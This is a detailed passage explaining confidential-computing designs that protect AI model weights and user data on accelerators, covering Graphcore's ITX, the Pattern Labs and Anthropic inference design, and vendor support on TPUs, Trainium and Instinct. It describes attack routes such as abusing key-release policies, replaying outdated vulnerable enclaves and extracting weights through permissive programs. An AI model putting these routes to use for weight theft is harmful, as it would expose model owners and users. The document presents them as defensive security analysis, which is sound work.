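TEE.fail undermines Nvidia's GPUs because it can read the memory of the confidential virtual machine they depend on. Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore had already built an accelerator that doesn't need one. In their design, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a model's owner encrypts the model for the accelerator, and the server's CPU handles only ciphertext.

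In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe the design and the chip they tested it on. They say their 2020 prototype was the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing, and they hope other chip designers will use it as a blueprint.

The Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) is Graphcore's accelerator. The GC200 version has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory on the chip, for a total of about 900 megabytes. The cores alternate between computing on the data in their own memory and exchanging data with each other or the host. Before the program starts, a compiler decides what each core will do and when.

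Vaswani and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, has physical access to the server, and can alter anything that crosses the PCIe link. They also assume that attackers control the factory once the chip's design is final. An accelerator that can withstand such an attacker needs several additions:

| Addition | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| A secret unique to each device | A fake or simulated chip passing attestation |
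| Measurement of the firmware at each start | Altered firmware going unnoticed |
| A mode that closes the chip to the host | The host reading weights through PCIe |
| Erasure of memory at every reset | The next user finding leftover data |
| Encryption engines as fast as the link | Anyone reading or altering data in transit |
| A check on the position of each block of data | The host repeating or reordering genuine blocks |
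| A program that fixes all transfers in advance | The host redirecting the computation |

### The root of trust and the device's identity

Attestation has to start from hardware that an attacker can't imitate. In ITX this is the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a separate microcontroller on the IPU's circuit board. The first program it runs can't be changed. When the CCU first starts, this program generates a random device secret that the manufacturer never learns, and stores it where no later program can read it.

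At each later start, the first program checks the manufacturer's signature on a second program, which creates the keys. A third program manages the TEE and signs the attestation reports. In simplified form, the CCU derives three keys:

card key = F(device secret)

platform key = F(device secret, hash of second program)

attestation key = F(device secret, hash of second program, hash of third program)

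The function F is infeasible to reverse. If a flaw in the third program exposes the attestation key, updating the program changes its hash and therefore the key. An attacker can't calculate the new key without the device secret. On AMD's Milan processors, by contrast, researchers obtained the seed itself and could calculate the keys for newer firmware.

An update to the second program changes the platform key, and the manufacturer can't calculate the new key because it doesn't know the device secret. The card key never changes, so the card uses it to sign the new platform key. A separate certificate lists the hash of the approved update. Anyone who checks the signature and the certificate can trust the updated card without sending it back to the manufacturer.

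Because the second program has the card key, a malicious version could falsely identify itself as a different version, though it would need the manufacturer's signature to run. Vaswani and colleagues describe a stronger variant in which only the first program has the card key, but they left it out of the prototype to keep the first program simple.

A factory worker could also replace the whole microcontroller with one that runs malicious firmware. To detect this, the manufacturer would put a secret in the first program of each batch, deliver the firmware encrypted, and later ask each finished board to prove that it has the secret.

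### Closing the chip to the host

Normally, a host can read an IPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe. To prepare a protected job, the CCU waits until all transfers finish, switches the IPU into "trusted mode" and erases the cores' memory. From then on, only the CCU and the board's control microcontroller can access the settings and memory. The attestation report includes the setting that turns this mode on.

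The only way out of trusted mode is a reset. An ordinary IPU reset leaves the cores' memory intact, so an attacker could otherwise wait for the weights to load, reset the chip and read them. ITX extends the reset to erase the memory and the encryption keys. If someone resets the whole board during a job, the control microcontroller erases the cores' memory before it reconnects the host.

### Encryption at the speed of the link

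The IPU has four encryption engines between its PCIe connection and its cores, two for each direction. Each engine handles 16 gigabytes a second, so each pair matches the link's 32 gigabytes a second in its direction. Each engine can keep 16 keys loaded, which lets it work on data from different owners.

Data travels in blocks of up to 1,024 bytes. Each block starts with a 16-byte label and ends with a 16-byte authentication code, which leaves up to 992 bytes for data. The labels and codes take up about 3% of the traffic. The encryption method is AES-GCM, which Nvidia also uses.

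A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 3,072 bytes and needs four blocks. Suppose a core requests the second block and the host sends the third. The block is genuine, so the engine accepts its authentication code. But its label identifies it as the third block, so the program on the core raises an alarm. The CCU can then stop the job and erase the chip.

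Labels suit the IPU better than Nvidia's message counts because labels let many cores fetch data at the same time without following a single order.

Labels also have to be unique. If AES-GCM encrypts two blocks with the same key and label, an observer can combine the ciphertexts so that the encryption cancels out. ITX relies on the compiler to prevent this. The compiler builds each label from the data stream's name and the block's position in the stream, and the program writes each stream only once.

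The link can run at full speed partly because the CPU does no encryption during the job. The owners encrypt their data before uploading it, and the host just copies the encrypted data, so ITX avoids the CPU bottleneck that slows transfers to Nvidia's B200.

### The compiler and the runtime

The owner compiles the training program on a computer in a "clean room", away from the cloud. The compiler, which accepts PyTorch or TensorFlow programs, divides each layer of the model among the cores and plans every transfer. It then encrypts the finished program and writes a manifest, which lists the program's hash, the data streams, and the points in the job where the CCU must load new keys.

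The runtime, the server software that feeds the IPU, follows the manifest, but the owner doesn't have to trust the runtime. If it requests the wrong key, decryption fails and the job stops. The server's administrator can therefore still prevent the job from finishing.

Unlike in a confidential virtual machine, the framework therefore doesn't have to run on the server next to the model. A malicious package like the one in PyTorch Lightning could still get into the clean room and read the weights, but it couldn't send them out directly if the room is offline.

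It might instead alter the compiler. The IPU's engines encrypt outgoing data only if the program on the core marks it for encryption, so an altered compiler could presumably produce a program that sends the weights to the host unencrypted. Attestation would report that program's hash correctly. Vaswani and colleagues therefore count the framework and the compiler as trusted.

### Training together without a protected CPU

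Suppose a company has designed a model for reading medical scans, and two hospitals have scans to train it on. The hospitals won't show the scans to the company or to each other, and nobody trusts the cloud provider. With ITX, they could proceed as follows:

1. All three review the training program and compile it themselves. They check that they get identical results.
2. The company encrypts the compiled program and the starting weights. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key. They upload everything to the IPU server.
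3. The CCU prepares the chip and makes a fresh pair of keys. It signs a report that covers the manifest, the chip's settings, the three parties' certificates and its new public key.
4. Each party checks the report. If satisfied, it uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret with the CCU, and sends its data key and a random number under that secret.
5. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines. A small loader on each core fetches and starts the program. The parties can now go offline.
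6. The IPU encrypts the trained model with a key derived from all three random numbers. Only the recipients that the parties agreed on get this key.

The host only ever has access to ciphertext and details such as the position in each data stream. The company never sees the scans, although a trained model can reveal something about its training data to whoever receives the model.

Training jobs also have to survive failures, so the IPU regularly saves encrypted checkpoints. Their key is also derived from every party's random number, so the job can resume only if every party supplies its number again. But the host could hide the newest checkpoint and supply an older one. ITX can't detect this because it has no trusted storage to record which checkpoint is the newest.

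In the first step, the parties get identical programs only if the compiler produces exactly the same output on different machines. Comparing the programs also won't expose a poisoned compiler if all three parties use it, since each will get the same malicious program.

### What the IPU made easier

All of the IPU's working memory is on the chip, so an attacker has no memory module to connect an interposer to. The designers therefore didn't have to encrypt traffic between the cores and their memory. The memory also responds in a fixed time, so the cores don't need caches or speculative execution, two common sources of leaks in CPUs.

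The drawback is limited memory capacity: a 70-gigabyte model would need at least 78 IPUs for its weights alone. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, mentions that some IPU systems can have extra memory chips on the board, but leaves them out of scope.

The H100's much larger memory can also stay unencrypted, because it is in the same package as the processor. A chip with memory outside the package needs to encrypt that memory, preferably with a non-deterministic scheme, because TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption.

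ITX also gives the whole IPU to one job at a time, so no other customer's program can observe that job from the same chip. A GPU designer could easily copy this rule.

The IPU's advance scheduling is harder for other chip designers to copy. An IPU program contains its entire schedule, so the owner can approve the schedule in advance and the host can't change it. A GPU's driver sends commands while the program runs, so either the owner has to trust the driver or the designer has to change how the GPU accepts commands. A fixed schedule also gives an observer less to measure. *Telekine*, by Hunt, Jia and colleagues, demonstrated an attack on GPUs through side channels, which it said earlier designs for GPU TEEs did not address. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an IPU's host can time a whole batch of training data but not each layer of the model.

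This suits training, which repeats the same steps on batches of the same size. A public chat service is less regular, because requests arrive at any time and engines such as vLLM decide at each step which to run. ITX could serve a small, fixed group of users by giving each one a key. For a large and changing group, Vaswani and colleagues propose a front end in a CPU's TEE, which would receive requests and re-encrypt them in batches for the IPU. Anyone who broke into that TEE could read the requests, but the weights could stay safe if their key went only to the CCU. The front end needs much less software than a full virtual machine and can run on a different server from the IPU.

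### Earlier research designs

Two of ITX's designers, Stavros Volos and Kapil Vaswani, had earlier worked on securing GPUs in *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018). *Graviton* let the driver keep managing the GPU's memory but removed its direct access to protected areas. The driver had to send each request to the GPU's command processor, which recorded who owned each piece of memory and blocked any request that would let one program access another's memory. Several customers could therefore share a GPU, which ITX does not allow. But the application and the software that sent work to the GPU had to run inside a CPU's TEE.

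Graviton's reported overhead was 17% to 33%. The lower figure, for training an image classifier, assumes a hardware engine for decrypting commands, whose performance the researchers could only estimate. In their emulation, training ran 53% slower. Graviton also decrypted data with a program on the GPU, which increased the time to copy 64 megabytes from 11 milliseconds to 177. ITX avoids that delay by using dedicated engines for decryption.

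Other designs put the changes elsewhere. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the design in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) requires changes to the CPU and its PCI connection. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a TEE for GPUs in software, partly because new hardware takes a long time to reach production.

### The tests

Unlike Graviton, ITX ran on real hardware. The on-chip parts occupy less than 1% of the GC200 and required no changes to its cores or memory. That figure excludes the CCU, which is a separate chip.

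Vaswani and colleagues used one IPU on a development board to train three sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on 50,000 small pictures. In a talk on the paper, they said the chip ran at 900 megahertz out of a possible 1,400. The times below follow from the training speeds they reported.

| Model | Normal mode | Trusted mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 58 seconds | 92 seconds | 58% |
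| ResNet-56 | 181 seconds | 207 seconds | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 1,089 seconds | 1,123 seconds | 3% |

The overhead of less than 5% reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the largest model. The delay is about half a minute in every case, because almost all of it comes from setting up the TEE and closing it down. Encryption during training accounts for only 4% of it. Half a minute adds about 0.04% to a job that lasts a day.

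These tests put little load on the encryption engines. The fastest model processed only about 27,000 pictures a second, or 84 megabytes at one byte per colour value, and the link can carry nearly 400 times as much. The tests therefore didn't measure how a job that keeps the link busy would perform, although the engines' design speed suggests it would do well.

Vaswani and colleagues also found that the protected IPU was 13 to 17 times as fast as a confidential virtual machine on a 48-core AMD server. Without protection on either machine, the IPU was 12 to 20 times as fast, so the comparison mostly shows that accelerators train networks faster than CPUs do.

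The prototype's software was incomplete in ways that matter for security. It supported only one IPU and could not resume a job from a checkpoint. It put the program and all the data under one key region, so the tests did not cover the separate keys that the hospitals in the earlier example would need. The loader also did not check the hash of the decrypted program. Without this check, the host can supply a different program from the one named in the attested manifest.

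### Attacks left out

The development board is open to physical attack. The CCU sends the encryption keys to the IPU across the board, and an attacker who taps that connection can read them. The attacker can also falsify the measurement of the control microcontroller's firmware. The prototype removes the CPU's memory from the trusted computing base, but someone with the skills for TEE.fail could look for the keys on this connection instead. Vaswani and colleagues say a later chip could avoid this by including the root of trust on the same piece of silicon.

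The links between IPUs are also unencrypted, so an attacker could read or alter the traffic. This would affect every large model, since they have to be spread over many IPUs. The solution is to add a set of encryption engines for each link, though Nvidia's experience with NVLink suggests that this would slow communication somewhat.

ITX does not defend against someone who measures the chip's power use, probes the inside of the package or tampers with it during manufacture. An observer can also see how much data the IPU fetches and when. Vaswani and colleagues argue that this reveals little about a typical training job beyond the number and size of its batches.

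### From prototype to product

ITX appears to have remained a prototype. Vaswani and colleagues call it experimental, say that "significant work remains" before production, and describe device certification as conditional on a manufacturer adopting ITX. GC200 chips contain the encryption engines, but a customer would also need a board with a CCU, the modified compiler and certificates from the manufacturer.

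Graphcore was in a poor position to finish the work. By the time the paper appeared in July 2023, only one of the paper's 12 authors still worked at the company. Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank* reports that a deal with Microsoft had fallen through, that American export rules had forced Graphcore out of China, and that it came close to bankruptcy in 2023. It is unclear whether the failed deal was related to ITX.

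The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, after what *Europe’s AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026) describes as commercial struggles. It has since invested more, including $457 million in April 2026 (Hawley, 2026, *SoftBank Injects $450M Into Graphcore as AI Hardware Push Deepens*). Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank* says Graphcore is developing a chip named Izanagi with Ampere, another SoftBank company, which makes server CPUs. Izanagi would combine the two companies' designs. To revive ITX, its designers could start from a tested set of encryption engines, but they would still have to move the root of trust onto the chip and encrypt the links between chips.

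## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

ITX appears never to have reached customers, so AI companies have to protect their models on the accelerators they can buy or rent. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever of these chips is easiest to attack.

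*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a general design for serving a model on such hardware. It gives principles and a long list of risks but no measurements, and it doesn't cover training.

### Three parties and their secrets

The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from everyone else. The data owner, usually a user, wants to hide prompts and answers. The service provider runs the hardware and has no secrets of its own to protect in this design. It wants to assure the other two that it can't read theirs.

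Suppose a hospital uses an AI company's model to summarize patient records, and the AI company rents its servers from a cloud provider. If the system works, the cloud provider sees neither the model's weights nor the records, the AI company never sees the records, and the hospital gets its summaries without getting the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the model and hiding the data as separate goals, and a system can pursue one or both. If it protects only the weights, the provider's web server can decrypt the hospital's request and pass it to the TEE in readable form. To hide the records as well, the hospital's software has to check the TEE's attestation and encrypt the request so that only the TEE can read it. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced open-source Google software that does this.

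### The loader

The program inside the TEE, a "model loader and invoker", decrypts the weights, loads the model, runs it on each request and returns the answer. The provider's ordinary programs start the loader and carry its messages to the outside world through a single channel.

The loader's code is not secret, so it must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. It should also work with many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes, which would make it much easier to audit than an engine such as vLLM.

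The weights arrive protected by envelope encryption. The model owner encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays on the key server. At startup, the loader sends its attestation report and the encrypted data key to the key server. If the report is acceptable, the server decrypts the data key and encrypts it again so that only that loader can decrypt it. Only the data key, perhaps 32 bytes, has to pass through the server, rather than the 810 gigabytes of weights in the 405-billion-weight model described earlier.

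### Where to keep the keys

The simplest option is to use the cloud provider's own key service as the key server, since it may already be able to check the provider's attestations. For example, when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced attestation for whole servers, it let customers restrict a key in its key service to servers that pass the check (AWS, 2025).

The weakness is that people can edit the policy that decides who may use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a model owner that uses AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the policy to allow their own requests, and asks the key service to decrypt. The attacker doesn't have to break the TEE or forge an attestation. The LiteLLM malware collected cloud credentials that might have been enough for this attack. The cloud provider could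 also bypass the policy, although the design is supposed to protect the weights from the provider.

A model owner can instead run a key server on its own machines. This removes the provider's control over the key, but the loader has to reach the server over an outside network. The owner's engineers also have to store the keys safely and check attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in either could expose the weights.

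Google offers an intermediate option. According to Lugani and Narjala, customers of its Confidential Space service can have Intel check the attestation before a key is released. This helps customers who doubt Google's verification, but presumably not if an intruder can change the rules for releasing the key.

The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE, as RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. This leaves no outside copy to steal but is the hardest option to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage and no secret from which to derive the same key again after a restart. On these TEEs, the program that holds the key has to run continuously and keep the key in its encrypted memory.

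Updating the program is also difficult, because each new version has a new measurement and the old version needs a rule for when to release the key to it. If the old version accepts any update with the owner's signature, a thief who can sign an update can get the weights. And if the key is in the same TEE as a faulty inference engine, an intruder who gets into the engine may be able to take the key along with the weights, then decrypt any other model that uses the same key.

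For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a loader needs it. If one server restarts once a week and the key server connects for 10 minutes each time, the key server is reachable for about 0.1% of the week. With 1,000 servers restarting at different times, the key server would be online for 10,000 of the week's 10,080 minutes, so the precaution suits only small deployments.

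None of these arrangements protects an unencrypted copy of the model left over from training. The model owner can destroy such copies after encrypting the model, or train it inside a TEE so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside the TEE.

### Two ways to include an accelerator

The loader runs on a CPU or an accelerator, but most of the arithmetic has to happen on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

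In the first, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. If only the accelerator decrypts the weights, as in Graphcore's ITX, no program on the CPU needs a TEE. Alternatively, a CPU's TEE may decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, as with Nvidia's GPUs.

The second approach attaches an unprotected accelerator to a CPU's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it "not airtight" because the CPU sends data to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone who taps the PCIe link could read the weights as they pass. The paper also mentions side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from signals such as timing. The accelerator may also have debugging tools that can copy its memory, or counters that reveal what it is doing. The builders therefore have to switch these features off and isolate the accelerator's memory by other means.

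They can attach the accelerator in one of two ways:

- Hardware lets only the TEE use the accelerator. It might reserve certain CPU cores for the TEE and stop all others from communicating with the chip. It might also create a region of the accelerator's memory that the CPU can write to but only the accelerator can read.
- The whole virtual machine becomes the TEE, including the accelerator. This needs no special handling, but it puts a full operating system inside the boundary.

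Treating the accelerator as part of the virtual machine doesn't by itself stop the host from reading its memory. On an ordinary H100, the host can read the GPU's memory over PCIe unless the hypervisor blocks access, so the model owner has to trust the hypervisor or its supplier.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of scope, which is a large omission for any model that needs more than one chip.

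### Google's TPUs

Google uses its TPUs for Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models for AI features on devices such as its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a phone connects to a front-end server in an AMD confidential virtual machine and checks that server's attestation. Other protected servers then pass the request to machines with TPUs.

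Google extended its security hardware to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation. It describes the result as a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", and says that nobody can open a command shell on these machines, even in an emergency.

Google's internal systems check the TPU machines' attestation, using reference values that Google holds. A user's phone checks the front end and relies on Google's systems for the rest. Google also publishes hashes of the programs it runs, so outsiders can tell when one has changed, but a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. Because Google both owns the model and runs the service, Private AI Compute doesn't show whether another company could keep its model weights secret from Google.

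For such companies, protection on TPUs has taken longer. elsiejang1 reports that a Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support accelerator-level confidential computing. In June 2026, the confidential AI products that Lugani and Narjala announced still ran on Nvidia GPUs. Apple's service on Google Cloud did too, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026).

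On 9 November 2026, AMD announced that its fifth-generation EPYC server processors were powering Google's TPU 8tx, "the first cloud Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) system with hardware-enforced confidential computing". A Google vice-president, quoted in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), also called this a first for cloud TPUs.

AMD says the system verifies the TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. The weights stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the way to the TPU. This resembles TDISP, the industry standard that Blackwell GPUs are also meant to use. AMD promises "hardware isolation" while the TPU computes, but this may mean access control without memory encryption, as on the H100. The TPU 8tx also relies on a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, the kind from which TEE.fail extracted signing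 keys.

TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* says the TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, which normally has Google's Axion CPU as its host. TechRadar thinks Google switched to AMD because its audited software for confidential computing works only on x86 processors. It also says that Google had not published important security details by 15 November, and that its documentation still said customers couldn't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. So the TPU 8tx is best treated as an announcement until Google documents how customers can use and check it.

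### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's approach depends on Nitro, its system of custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. AWS says Nitro gives the company's operators no mechanism to access a customer's server or the data the customer sends to an accelerator.

In April 2024, AWS announced a plan to let customers decrypt sensitive data directly into an accelerator after attestation, starting with Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Until then, Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's small TEEs, had worked only on CPUs. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of AWS's goals was to encrypt every externally accessible link between the devices.

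The feature that became generally available in September 2025 attests a whole server. A security module called NitroTPM reports the hash of the machine image, and the key service compares it with the expected value. In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed Trainium2 servers among those that could use NitroTPM, but did not list Trainium3 servers.

This is close to the paper's option of treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE. A model owner can lock out its own administrators and prove it has done so, but it must still trust AWS, which makes both the hypervisor and the module that signs the evidence. elsiejang1 found no public evidence that Trainium encrypts its own memory.

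AWS says its newer CPUs, beginning with Graviton2, AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake, always encrypt a server's main memory, although the Ritual employee's post on TEE.fail described Nitro as having no memory encryption. But only servers with AMD SEV-SNP switched on use a separate key for each virtual machine. Encryption under a shared key protects against someone who steals a memory module, but it does not by itself stop the hypervisor from reading a customer's data.

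AWS has stronger evidence that its hypervisor is secure than most providers have. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, cites an independent review from 2023, contractual terms that restrict operator access, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026. A machine-checked proof of 330,000 lines shows that this engine keeps virtual machines apart. DasSarma said this kind of verification was rare in 2022. The proof covers the code that separates customers, so it doesn't rule out an attack through a faulty inference engine inside one customer's server.

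Amazon has given little sign that its next chips will add native protection. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* covers Amazon's December 2026 announcements and mentions no such feature for Trainium4, which is due in the second half of 2027.

### AMD's and Intel's accelerators

AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, AMD's feature for bringing PCIe devices inside the virtual machine's trust boundary. elsiejang1 says SEV-TIO encrypts and authenticates the connection, but the GPU has no TEE of its own. This is safer than sending weights over an unencrypted link, but the design still depends on the CPU.

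Intel supplies the protected CPUs for many systems with Nvidia GPUs. It is unclear whether Intel's own accelerators, such as Gaudi, have any built-in protection.

| Accelerator | Protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium TPU | Hardened platform, attested by Google's own systems | In use for Private AI Compute |
| Google TPU 8tx | Verified, encrypted link to an AMD confidential virtual machine, plus isolation on the TPU | Announced in November 2026 |
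| Amazon Trainium2 | Attestation of the whole server, with trust in AWS | Available to customers |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Not on AWS's July list for this attestation | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to an AMD confidential virtual machine | Supported by design, extent of use unclear |

Nvidia's GPUs were therefore still the only widely sold accelerators with well-documented native protection. A company that also uses other chips can keep its most sensitive models on Nvidia hardware, but then it loses much of the benefit of having several suppliers.

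### Risks from the hardware and from its users

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic risks, which come from the components that every such system relies on, and introduced risks, which come from how engineers design and configure a particular system.

The systemic risks listed in the paper include flaws in the CPU, the hypervisor and the accelerator, tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre, and theft of a key that signs attestations. The TEE.fail attack extracted such a key from an Intel server four months after the paper appeared. The paper's general advice for these risks is to watch for newly disclosed flaws and install patches quickly, but Intel had no patch that could fix the flaw that TEE.fail exploited. The checks on a server's location that followed TEE.fail are a better defence.

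Encrypted weights also need some protection, because attackers can copy them and wait. The key might leak in a few years, or a quantum computer might break the encryption. The weights of an ordinary commercial model would probably have lost most of their value by then, but a model that can help someone build a weapon might still be dangerous.

Retired versions of the loader are among the most serious introduced risks. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw that let an attacker run code on the server with a malicious video. Suppose a model owner approves an image with the new version but forgets to remove the old image from the key server's list. An attacker who controls the host can start the old image, which passes attestation and receives the key. The attacker can then send it the malicious video and read the weights.

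Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The defence is to remove an old measurement as soon as possible, but any server that hasn't updated by then can't get a key when it restarts. Operators have to do this regularly because vLLM often releases security fixes.

A TEE can also run in a debug mode, which lets engineers watch the program and read its memory. The attestation report should show whether debug mode is on, but the key server has to check that field. If the server releases a key to a TEE in debug mode, the host's administrators can probably read the weights.

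The host carries all the loader's network traffic, so it can also impersonate other machines. When the loader looks up the key server's address, the host can supply a false one. The loader's certificate check should detect the false server, but if a bug makes the loader skip this check, the host can intercept and change the messages. The host couldn't read the data key, because the real key server encrypts it for the loader. But it could supply a different key and a different model, and users would get answers from a model the attacker had chosen.

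Encryption methods can safely cover only a limited amount of data with one key or in one message, which is a problem for large models. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so an 810-gigabyte model must be split into at least 12 messages, each with a different starting value. Reusing a starting value under the same key is as dangerous as repeating a label in ITX.

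### Removing software from the TEE

The introduced risks that the paper lists also include any flaw in software inside the TEE, such as the Linux kernel, Docker or PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise builders to start from an empty container image, add only the libraries the loader needs, and audit whatever they can't remove.

A Python inference engine can partly follow this advice. The finished image doesn't need a text editor, a command shell or pip. If the model handles only text, the image may not need the video libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg either, and without them the malicious-video attack on vLLM would have failed. In the earlier calculation, cutting a project's dependencies from 150 to 40 would lower the yearly chance that an attacker compromises at least one of them from 14% to about 4%.

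The remaining software is still large. The engine needs the Python interpreter, PyTorch (more than a million lines of code), Nvidia's libraries, the GPU driver and an operating-system kernel. Removing unused packages also doesn't fix flaws in the code that remains. SGLang's unsafe message channels and vLLM's faulty API-key check were in the engines' own code or in code their web interfaces needed.

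Compiling GPU code while the engine runs causes another difficulty. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that if changes to the software on a server's disk survive a restart, the server's measurement changes and the server can no longer get its key. vLLM saves compiled GPU code in a cache. An operator can compile the code in advance and include it in the measured image, or delete the cache at every restart and accept a slower start. Compiling in advance might also let the operator leave out the compiler, but only if the compiled code covers every case the engine will meet on that type of GPU.

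NVIDIA promotes the opposite approach, a Kubernetes design that runs existing containers inside TEEs without changes to the application. This is far more convenient, which is how a company can end up with its whole inference stack inside the boundary.

### Reproducible builds

Even if everybody has read the loader's source code, the program in the TEE might not match it. An attacker or one of the three parties could have changed the program during the build. If the AI company builds the loader, the hospital can't be sure the company hasn't added a way to copy patient records. If the cloud provider builds it, the AI company has the same worry about its weights.

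The remedy is a reproducible build, which lets every party rebuild the software independently, as described for PyTorch, and compare hashes. Many ordinary builds fail to be reproducible for trivial reasons. For example, a compiler may write the current time into its output, so builds of the same source at 10:00 and 10:05 have different hashes. Engineers can avoid such differences by keeping the recorded time, file order and tool versions constant.

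For a typical loader, three steps have to be reproducible: compiling the program, packing it into a container image, and turning that into an image for the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Google's Bazel as a build tool that supports this for Google's Confidential Space.

For a Python inference engine, packing is the easier part, because two parties with the same lock file can assemble the same packages into the same image. But if the lock file had listed LiteLLM 1.107.0, everyone who used it would have built the same malicious image.

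To get further, the parties would also have to compile PyTorch from source, using identical versions of many compilers and libraries. They can't compile Nvidia's closed libraries because they don't have the source, so they have to trust Nvidia's copy. Outsiders therefore can't make a complete reproducible build of a standard vLLM server for Nvidia GPUs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two alternatives. Analysts can compare a compiled program with its source using a tool such as BinDiff, but this would be slow for libraries as large as PyTorch's. The parties can also use a program that a third party has built and checked, but then they have to trust that party's work.

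Build tools need checking too. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk that showed that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone who controlled the network could have replaced the tools with versions that put malicious code into every TEE program they built.

### Moving the inference engine outside

Anthropic was working on a different way to deal with the size of the inference stack. Its blog post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanied the paper, describes a system in which most of the inference server runs outside the trusted part. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights. To the inference server, the loader appears as a "virtual accelerator" that it can send work to but can't inspect.

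Anthropic says that if the loader works correctly, the data stays confidential "*no matter what the rest of the system does*". Engineers could then update the inference server every day without re-auditing the whole stack. An attacker who exploited a flaw like those in vLLM or SGLang would control the server that schedules requests, but the decrypted weights would not be in that server's memory.

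Anthropic doesn't say how large the loader is. If it had 20,000 lines, one person could read it in 100 hours at 200 lines an hour, compared with almost 6,000 hours for PyTorch's main code. The accelerator's driver and an operating system would presumably have to run beside the loader, and they could be much larger than it.

The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. This moves much of the risk to the build system. In October 2026, LiteLLM's pipeline signed a malicious release after an attacker used stolen tokens to satisfy a two-person rule. Anthropic's build system would need stronger controls than LiteLLM's.

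A signed program could also be too permissive. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a small block of weights, with 4 and 5 in the first row and 7 and 2 in the second. The input (1, 0) returns 4 and 7, and the input (0, 1) returns 5 and 2, so two harmless-looking requests reveal all four weights. Anthropic's loader encrypts its results, so an attacker would also need access to a machine that can decrypt them. It would be safer to let programs return only the model's final answer. elsiejang1 lists this among RAND's requirements for its second-highest security level, which forbid code in the TEE from outputting weights, keys or intermediate values.

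This design protects users' prompts less than it protects the weights. A separate API server decrypts each prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again for the loader. Anthropic's post says the API server's security is just as important but doesn't describe it.

The system also requires more trust in the cloud provider than the paper's design does. The paper assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the hypervisor. Anthropic planned to rely on its providers for hypervisor security and for physical security at the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. Its loader would therefore protect the weights mainly from flaws in Anthropic's own serving software and much less from Amazon or Google.

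Anthropic was considering further controls in the loader. The loader might require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that looks for harmful requests, before running the model. Anthropic might also add a limit on how fast data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights. A model that sends 32 users 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes per token, sends 6,400 bytes a second. With a limit of 100,000 bytes a second, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take about 94 days, compared with 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. An attacker who controlled 100 servers running the same model could copy a different part from each and finish in about a day, so the combined output of all the servers also has to be limited.

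In the post, Anthropic said it was "too soon to forecast" what designs or features would come of the research, and it did not report running any Claude model behind such a loader. It asked chip designers to build confidential computing into their accelerators, because a root of trust attached to the accelerator would leave much less for the loader and the cloud provider to protect.

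## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: less software to trust

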